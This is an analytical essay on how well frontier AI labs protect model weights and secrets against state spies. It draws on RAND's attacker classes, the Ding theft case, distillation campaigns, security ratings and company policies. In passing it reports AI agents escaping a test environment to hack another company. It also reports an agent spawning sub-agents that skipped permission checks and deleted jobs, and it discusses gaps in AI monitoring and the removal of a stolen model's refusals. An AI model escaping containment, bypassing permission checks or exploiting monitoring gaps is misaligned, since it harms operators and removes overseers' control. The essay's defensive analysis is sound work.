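Until recently, a spy targeting an AI company would mainly have wanted its models or the research behind them. Anthropic now also knows of thousands of unpatched flaws in software that governments and companies use worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI both know something about weak encryption that foreign intelligence services would very much like to learn.

These secrets are much easier to carry away than model weights, which run to terabytes. If each of Anthropic's 37,966 findings took up 20 kilobytes, they would total about 760 megabytes, and a defender watching for unusually large transfers might not notice the theft. An employee might memorize the idea behind an attack on encryption.

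A state with a copy of the list would also learn which of its own secret flaws the company had found. It could then use those flaws heavily before the patches arrived, or stop using them before investigators noticed. A criminal or a minor intelligence service could gain as much from the list as a leading state, because using it would not require the computing power needed to run a stolen model.

The list of flaws loses value as software makers issue patches, while a stolen model can go on finding new ones. Many of the findings are probably of little use to a spy, and a state with a good model of its own could find some of them anyway. The encryption weaknesses should keep their value for longer, because messages that a spy has already recorded remain exposed even after everyone has switched to safer encryption.

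A thief could also look outside Anthropic. Six outside security firms review its findings, and reports have gone to the maintainers of 680 projects, some of whom are probably volunteers with little security of their own. Glasswing partners hold findings too, and Gold Eagle may as well. Each holds only some of the findings, so Anthropic is the richest target but perhaps not the easiest. Thieves have taken this kind of secret before, from the NSA and Trenchant.

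## How could a state take a model's weights, and is any known to have done so?

Nobody has publicly established that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. A state could try to take them by exploiting secret software flaws, stealing a password, recruiting an employee, going through a supplier or getting into a building. In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, a Google engineer used his work access to take thousands of pages of technical documents, but no weights. According to US agencies, Chinese companies have also copied abilities of American models by asking them questions and training their own models on the answers.

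### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes in unusual detail how a model could be stolen. Its 32 interviewees included eight security staff from frontier AI companies, six national security officials, six experts from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The other ten were senior or former staff of AI companies.

RAND drew on experts and published work to list possible ways to steal a model's weights, then looked for real attacks that had used them. It kept a method if it found such an attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that never became public. The final list has 38 methods.

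RAND also sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind an attack, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A lab at SL3, for example, can probably withstand attackers up to OC3.

| Class | Who attacks, and for how long | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
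| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an employee with access and much less money | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | About 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | About 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

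The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can run some at OC4 and others at OC5. RAND estimates that the strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. According to a 2013 *Washington Post* report cited by RAND, the United States carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The defence a lab needs therefore depends on how much a state wants its model, which could change quickly if the lab announces a much stronger one.

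RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly make a similar claim. In 2024 it judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Security reviews have since placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*.

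### Which routes are open to which attacker

Four of the 38 routes use software flaws to run the attacker's code, four use stolen or guessed credentials such as passwords and keys, and seven involve physical access. Others go through suppliers, people inside the lab, badly guarded extra copies of the weights, or the AI software itself.

RAND scored each route's chance of success in a single operation, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Some of the scores are below.

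| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw that the target has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A single unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unknown flaws in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credentials left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
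| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribed or cooperating employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

An amateur has roughly an even chance of succeeding with three of the 38 routes: unpatched known flaws, tricking staff and exposed credentials. A standard state operation scores 5 on nine routes, and a top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20.

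These RAND numbers estimate the chance that a route brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain, so the chance of losing a model can be lower. If an operation needs three steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole operation succeeds about 51 percent of the time. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary, widely available protections, which is roughly SL1. A frontier lab with better defences should be harder to attack.

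But a state can try more than once. If each operation had a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a failure may alert the lab.

The scores for states are also the least certain. RAND's experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and RAND suspected that its scores might be too low because states probably have methods that outsiders haven't seen. It also assumed that the thief was a foreign state. A lab would have a much harder time protecting its model from its own government, which could use its legal and police powers.

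The scores for weaker attackers may be out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI systems available in April 2026 made hacking ability much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND experiment found no statistically significant benefit from AI help. If the newer result holds outside test conditions, some operations that needed a skilled professional in 2024 may now be open to an amateur. This would not much change what the strongest states can do, but labs would face more intruders at once, and a state operation might be harder to pick out among them.

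### When a state needs a secret flaw

Only one of the nine routes on which a standard state operation scores 5 depends on a flaw unknown to the product's maker. A state could get into an average company without using its secret flaws, and would often prefer to, since each use of a secret flaw risks exposing it.

In several of RAND's examples, intruders got far without using a previously unknown software flaw. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had patched the flaw more than two years earlier. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft, Samsung and the chip maker Nvidia, mostly by deceiving people. Intruders got into the network of the American retailer Target by first breaking into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to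 it.

Secret software flaws, or zero-days, matter more once a lab has closed the easier routes to its weights. RAND advises labs aiming for SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, including zero-days.

The number of secret flaws, or zero-days, an attacker holds may matter more than whether it has any. RAND argues that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50. A lab can often contain the first attacker with monitoring and a second barrier behind the one that failed. The second attacker may be able to defeat those too, since both are software with flaws of their own. RAND sets benchmarks of two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and attributes the four at SL4 partly to attackers' access to many zero-days.

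A government's supply of software flaws could give its operations an advantage. RAND reports market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one zero-day, so the entire $10 million budget of an OC4 operation would buy only four at the top price. A state that already collects flaws through a law, a research programme or a subscription does not have to pay for each one out of the operation's budget. RAND's scores reflect this. They give a crime group a 60 to 80 percent chance of finding and using one unknown flaw, but only a 20 to 40 percent chance of having many. A standard state operation has a 60 to 80 percent chance of having many.

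RAND gives China's reporting law as an example of access at scale, and expects the Chinese government to see most zero-days reported from China before software makers patch them. RAND makes the same mistake as Microsoft about who hears of a flaw first, but the law could still give Chinese hackers many flaws at once. Most would be usable only briefly, and only flaws in products that a lab uses would help hackers attack that lab.

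The experts' opinions on access to zero-days at scale were among the most divided on the list. RAND's score of 4 for a standard state operation is a rough centre of those opinions, so it is weak evidence on the question where a secret supply of flaws would matter most.

Eight routes score 1 for the first three classes of attacker and higher for OC4, so mainly states can use them. They include placing a candidate in a job, putting pressure on the organisation, picking up signals that equipment gives off, and an armed break-in. Ordinary software flaws are not among them, and the closest is a weakness planted on purpose in a security product. A lab that prepared only for secret flaws would still be exposed to most of these routes.

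### The software and hardware behind a model

A lab trains a model on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that often belong to a cloud company. RAND lists five settings in which the lab must protect the weights: training, research on the trained model, the lab's internal use, the public service customers reach over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. In each setting the computers must be able to read the weights to use them, so locking up one master copy is not enough.

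The operating systems, login systems, networking equipment and staff laptops and phones around the weights are much the same at a lab as at a bank. The lab also uses specialised software for training and running models, much of which it may get from outside suppliers or free software projects. RAND scored attacks through existing flaws in this AI software at 4 for a crime group and 5 for a top-priority state operation, and warned that the situation could change very quickly.

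Public catalogues give an idea of how many weaknesses such technology contains. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical-severity flaws over the previous decade. Of the flaws discovered in 2022, at least 186 had been exploited by January 2024, and users of a crowdsourced database rated 47 of those as highly valuable to attackers. OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed, had 21 high-severity flaws in nine years, even though it is widely used and many researchers examine it.

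About 6 percent of the flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers begin using in early 2026 were in AI products. The login credentials that intruders collected from one AI product might let a thief query a model at someone else's expense, but they would not give access to the weights.

These lists are weak evidence of how exposed a particular lab is. They cover widely used products, but a lab writes much of its own internal software, and flaws in that software are rarely listed publicly. Outsiders also don't know which listed products a lab runs or how fast it patches them. The lists do show that attackers look for flaws in AI software, and a state that knows what a lab runs could use the lists to choose its targets.

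### Leaked models and other break-ins

Some models have leaked with no sign that a state was involved. RAND says that one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice. It cites a language model from Meta, which leaked online in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Once the files were online, any government could download them without hacking the developer.

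Large companies that now build frontier models have lost other secrets to intruders. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010 and said had come from China, intruders began with targeted messages to staff and compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies. Google had no frontier model then. Charrier and colleagues described a China-linked campaign in 2025 against technology companies' intellectual property. Several such companies had frontier models by that time, but Charrier and colleagues did not report any theft of weights.

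According to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026), in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without orders from any state.

### The Google engineer

The clearest case of theft from a frontier developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned,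 he downloaded the files to his own computer.

The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, including plans for its chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors said Ding told possible investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. None of the accounts mentions model weights.

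In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for stealing trade secrets, and requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so. Prosecutors pointed to his presentations, which stressed China's national AI policy. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, saying that he wanted to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power.

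On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the others. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing the rest of his conviction by October.

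The US government still treated the case as a matter of foreign policy. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had also used against the exploit broker Operation Zero. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law covers people who take part in, support or benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the government did not have to show that the Chinese state was behind the theft.

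Ding's case is good evidence about theft by insiders. He was an engineer with a normal job who copied files for about a year and kept them for months afterwards, at a company with some of the best security staff in the world. The case is much weaker evidence about state espionage, because a judge who had heard all the evidence found the link to the state unproven. A well-run intelligence operation would presumably be more capable and harder to detect.

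Know-how like this can be worth as much as a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of stolen weights and stolen methods. Weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a better training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use it. By one estimate, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

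Methods are also much easier to take than weights. Participants in a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that an idea as important as the one behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A state that wants to build its own frontier models may therefore have less need to move terabytes of weights past a lab's defences than one that wants to use a particular model now.

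### How much the lack of a known theft proves

A state could have stolen frontier weights without the public learning of it. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites a Chinese group that acquired an NSA exploit and used it for at least four years before anyone discovered the flaw. Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools, took about three years to find out that a manager was selling them. A lab that discovered a theft might also keep quiet to protect its reputation or help an investigation.

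There is some evidence against a large theft that gave Chinese AI companies the weights of American models. US agencies accuse those companies of going to considerable trouble to get answers from American models, including recent ones, through resellers and shared accounts. A company that already had a model's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines. This does not rule out theft by an intelligence service that kept the model for itself.

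Similarities between models would not prove theft either. If a Chinese model behaved like an American one, its weights might have been stolen, but training on the American model's answers would produce the same resemblance.

### Copying abilities without breaking in

To distil another company's model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the other model's step-by-step reasoning is visible, the developer can train on that too. The developer's model picks up some of the other model's abilities in the subjects the questions covered.

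Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call the technique legitimate and useful in general. In September 2026 the agencies objected to companies using it on other firms' models on an industrial scale and against the terms of use. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that since at least late 2024 these companies had drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges.

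American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly bought access through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market intermediaries. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5, then a few months old, to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax tried to persuade Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies judged that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. They also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered the campaigns. Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had already come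 out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged several campaigns into one.

Distillation probably explains only part of Chinese companies' progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better methods, including distillation. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of V3. The agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware, so it evidently had large resources of its own to combine with what it copied.

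China responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The warning is about possible US action, so it neither supports nor rebuts the accusation.

RAND did not anticipate distillation on this scale in its 2024 scores. It gave the technique a 20 to 40 percent chance of success in a standard state operation and 40 to 60 percent in a top-priority one. Two years later, if the agencies are right, six companies were doing it routinely. RAND had noted that the difficulty of distillation could change very quickly. Its scores also estimated the chance of closely reproducing a model, while these companies only needed to improve their own.

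### Does distillation make theft less likely?

For a company that wants a better commercial model, distillation is probably more attractive than stealing weights. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, ten billion tokens cost under $50,000 to produce. Even if customers paid ten times as much, the total would be under $500,000, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The main legal risk is a breach of contract and a closed account. A company can also distill each new American model, whereas stolen weights become outdated as soon as the next model appears.

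An intelligence service may want abilities that the developer does not sell, such as the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. The service cannot distil a model that it has no way to query. A public model may also refuse the requests that interest the service most. Someone with a stolen copy can remove those refusals. According to the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, this takes far less money and skill than training a new model.

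Theft could also make distillation more productive. A state with a stolen copy could have it answer questions continuously, with no developer limiting or monitoring its use, and train Chinese companies' models on the answers. Those companies would get much of the benefit without handling the stolen copy.

Defences against distillation may also make stealing a model's weights more attractive by comparison. American agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive to make them less useful for training. A distiller could then not be sure its data were good, while a stolen copy would always give genuine answers. These defences may not work very well, however. Martindale reports that direct distillation may be simple enough to stop, but that companies can also buy records of other people's conversations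 with a model, which are much harder to control.

Distillation therefore probably lowers the incentive to steal publicly sold models but does little to protect those that labs keep private. The incentive would grow if labs kept more of their best models private or managed to stop distillation. Chinese companies would then lose their cheapest source of American AI capabilities, and their government would have more reason to try to steal the weights.

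## How well are leading AI companies defended against states?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminal hackers, but neither can reliably stop a leading intelligence service. Security reviewers reached roughly that conclusion about both companies, according to press reports in December 2026, and Anthropic had already acknowledged this about its own defenses in August. Outsiders know much less about the defenses of Google, Meta and the other developers.

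### The December ratings

On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. A lab at SL3 can probably withstand crime groups and dishonest employees. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report.

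Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that stopping a state like China takes much more.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Outside reviewers can miss both undisclosed defences and weaknesses that only staff would notice, so the true level could be higher or lower than the one they gave. But the reviewers would have to be wrong by about a full level to change the main conclusion, because SL4 is the first level meant to defend against state services.

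The case against OpenAI is weaker than the case against Anthropic, which also includes the company's own testimony. The evidence against OpenAI comes from the two unnamed sources, Rosen, and a break-in by a security start-up in July 2026.

A rating near SL3 is still a large improvement. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security staff recalls that the whole team in 2022 was two people working part-time. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The Washington Times (2024) summed up its findings by calling security at some of the top labs "pitiful". Before the December report, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, had also put frontier companies at about SL3. This agreement gives some support to the ratings, though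 both estimates may draw on the same public information.

### The attackers that Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models on 14 August 2026. According to an appendix on protecting model weights, its safeguards are meant to stop criminal hackers, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The appendix treats as "out of scope" both sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days, according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A chain is a series of flaws that an attacker uses one after another to get past several barriers.

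Anthropic's exclusion covers only states that have several secret flaws to use on one target. RAND's scores suggest that having this many is normal for a state operation. The safeguards are still supposed to stop a state that uses a stolen password or an old, unpatched flaw, as a criminal might.

Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar, and that it is investing heavily to meet it. Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' defences, and its own weakness looks less like its fault if every developer shares it. The claim is consistent with the rating for OpenAI, but for Google, Meta and the rest it is one competitor's opinion.

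Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to attack. AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make theft more attractive by comparison.

That third effect may still be weak, because Anthropic's defences against distillation are incomplete. The company shortens and paraphrases the reasoning that its models show to users, so that a rival learns less from it. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less in coding and hacking than models trained on the originals, but the results for biology were mixed. In August these defences applied in full only to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust"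 against efforts to get around them.

### What a thief would get

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, its strong hacking model, only by invitation. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but a wider set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's hacking ability without the classifiers. The invitation list limits who can send requests to Mythos 5, but it doesn't reduce the number of computers that hold the weights. A product with many customers probably runs on far more machines than an invitation-only model would.

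Anthropic also has a model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses it heavily in-house for coding and generating data. Anthropic described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump to Mythos. Outsiders can't query Model 2, so they can't distil it. A state that wanted it would have to break in, recruit an insider or build its own equivalent.

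### Ten controls, six with hidden caveats

The August report lists ten controls on the weights. Several limit who can reach them. Two people must approve access, staff log in with physical security keys from authorised devices, and holders of powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Other controls limit what an intruder could do after getting in. Only approved programs can run, the network is divided into zones, and systems block sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic also restricts where cloud storage can be located, monitors centrally for unusual activity, and caps the rate at which data can leave.

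Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and did not say which six. This is understandable, because a list of exceptions would be useful to a spy, but readers cannot tell whether a given control covers every system or only most of them. Outsiders also cannot compare the ten controls with RAND's requirements in any detail.

Some of these controls go back to a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding. The plan is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It also included fast patching of published flaws, sweeps of offices for listening devices, staged attacks by outside testers, and fake model weights, which could expose even an intruder who had used a zero-day.

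### Break-ins and blind spots

In July 2026 the start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. It reached the company's internal code and proposed a harmless change as proof. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported that Hacktron did this as part of a bug-finding programme and used Anthropic's Claude to help. Harjas infers that a state could easily steal OpenAI's secrets.

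That inference seems reasonable for secrets kept in the code. A small company reached the code with far fewer resources than an intelligence service has, and a lab's code can contain the training methods that a rival developer would most like to copy. The inference is weaker for model weights, which a lab can put behind further barriers, and the accounts of the break-in don't mention weights. A lab at SL3 should usually stop a team of about ten professionals, so the break-in is consistent with a rating just below that level.

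Anthropic had a smaller incident in the spring, when a few contractors at companies that label data for it exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models. They used the models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, for work outside their assignments. Anthropic did not detect this itself, but it cut off the access within 90 minutes of an outside tip in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not get into the company's core networks.

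Another case in the August report involved an employee rather than an intruder. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic had no record of what the agents did because its monitoring didn't cover this employee's AI use or the additional agents. It discovered them only because of the damage.

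The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. But its after-the-fact monitoring still leaves out some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters. That monitoring is designed to catch misbehaving AI, and a separate system watches for intruders. A spy who took over an employee's account could still use the gaps in the AI monitoring, especially by giving the work to an AI agent.

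Anthropic probably looks worse than its rivals partly because it discloses more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, and thought somewhat better of it afterward. A developer that publishes nothing of this kind may have had the same lapses.

### What the companies' policies promise

Several developers have published policies that link security to what a model can do. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model became able to, for example, help make weapons, the company would introduce stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the weights, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Each set of protections corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3.

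On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed what its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the standard.

RAND's description of an SL3 attacker includes an employee with access. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 but fall short of SL3, depending on which employees it counts as sophisticated. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, would probably count as sophisticated.

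In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do, and a public roadmap sets out the company's safety goals. One reason for the rewrite was that Anthropic might be unable to meet its higher levels alone. An unofficial summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

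thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises on which people had relied when making important decisions. The objection has force, because the original policy was supposed to tie Anthropic's hands. A company that promises a level of security before building a certain model, and then changes the promise when the model is near, has not restrained itself much. On the other hand, Anthropic could have kept the old wording and claimed to meet it. It told the public instead that it cannot stop the strongest attackers.

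Google DeepMind and OpenAI also set thresholds in 2025. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, SL3 for models that had sharply sped up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate a research team's work. The policy therefore covered state attackers, but only for a model more capable than any the company had announced. OpenAI required security controls that met its "High" standard for any model it rated "High" in a dangerous ability. For a model rated "Critical", it said it would halt development until it had written a suitable standard.

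Such policies change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own since 2023, five of them in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July. A company can rewrite its own promises, so its promises about weight security are most reliable when an outsider checks whether it is keeping them.

### Outside checks

The main check now planned in the United States comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", and the commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January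 2027.

It is too early to tell whether those standards will cover protecting model weights. "Internal controls" could include it, or could mean only how companies test and supervise their models. Under the timetable, companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Without a common standard, an auditor might check only whether a company follows its own policy. Anthropic could pass that test without any defence against states, because its policy doesn't promise one.

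An independent auditor with inside access could settle some of the present disagreement. RAND's reviewers lacked such access, according to Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff are judging their own work. The auditor could read the caveats on the six controls and test whether the other four work as described. A sensible standard would require the auditor to report a security level for each company, so that the public could compare companies without learning the details of their defenses.

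Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for large developers under which the theft of a covered model's weights would count as a "critical safety incident". A law that required companies to report such incidents would improve the evidence on whether these thefts happen, though only for thefts that companies notice.

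### Why the gap persists

Rosen's explanation is that strong security slows the work down. Companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. AI researchers depend on outside software, rented computing power and the free exchange of ideas with colleagues, so each measure would slow their progress. A company that took these measures while its rivals did not would fall behind.

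Rosen also thinks that the companies need help from the US government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. They have started to hire experts themselves, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A former intelligence officer knows how spies work but cannot pass on current secrets, such as which of a lab's products a foreign service has learned to break into.

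If the NSA knew of an undisclosed flaw in software that a lab used, it could not fully warn the lab without revealing the flaw. The equities charter allows protective advice in such cases, and frontier labs would be obvious candidates for it.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, puts more of the blame on the companies. She sees a mismatch between the dangers the labs describe and what they spend on security. They could do a lot more, she said, and "should frankly be required to".

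The two accounts explain different parts of the gap. RAND's doubts about whether protection is possible concern the strongest state attackers, and a company can reasonably say it can't solve that problem alone. But if the reviews are right that two of the world's best-funded AI companies have not fully reached even SL3, a lack of government help is a poor excuse. It is likelier that the companies chose to limit spending and move quickly.

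The cost argument also supports Neuberger's remedy, because if each company holds back for fear that its rivals would overtake it, a rule that binds all of them removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. Google DeepMind made a related point in 2025, warning that one company's security does much less good if others in the field do not follow. A company also has reason to spend less on security than the public would want, because it bears only part of the damage from a theft. It would lose some of its lead, while the victims of a hacking campaign run with the stolen model would bear the rest.

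An American rule would not slow Chinese developers, and companies could argue that the United States would lose its lead if the rule slowed them down. Harjas counters that a lead China can steal is not worth much, so the labs should secure their models before building systems that could automate AI research. That seems right if theft is likely and the thief has enough computing power to use the stolen models. If theft is unlikely, the country would be giving up speed to prevent a loss that might never happen. The nearest thing to a compromise is to require the strictest protection only for the few models that would do the most damage in foreign hands, and to let other work continue under lighter rules. That would be hard to arrange for Mythos 5, because a public product uses the same weights.

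## What protects a model when the attacker has a flaw nobody else knows?

A lab can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, but it can arrange its systems so that no single flaw leads to the model weights, and so that an intruder who reaches the weights still can't get them out. The best of these measures, such as a physical limit on how much data can leave a building, keep working even if the software around them has many flaws. But they take years to build, slow research, and suit a model the lab uses privately much better than one it sells to the public. No lab is known to have the full set in place, and specialists disagree about whether it would stop a determined leading state.

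### Making one flaw insufficient

Suppose a lab puts its weights behind several barriers, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of holding a usable secret flaw in each one. The chance of getting through *k* barriers is then 0.5^*k*, or 25 percent for two, 6 percent for four and 0.4 percent for eight, which is RAND's benchmark for SL5. If a state with a large stock of flaws had a 90 percent chance per barrier, it would get through four barriers 66 percent of the time and eight 43 percent of the time.

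The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but one flaw can defeat two products built on the same open-source component, as Log4j showed. Adding a security product can even increase the risk, because the product may contain a secret flaw and often has wide access to the network. State espionage groups often attack through such products. A lab therefore needs barriers of different kinds, including some that an attacker cannot defeat with code.

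### Fewer copies, fewer people, less code

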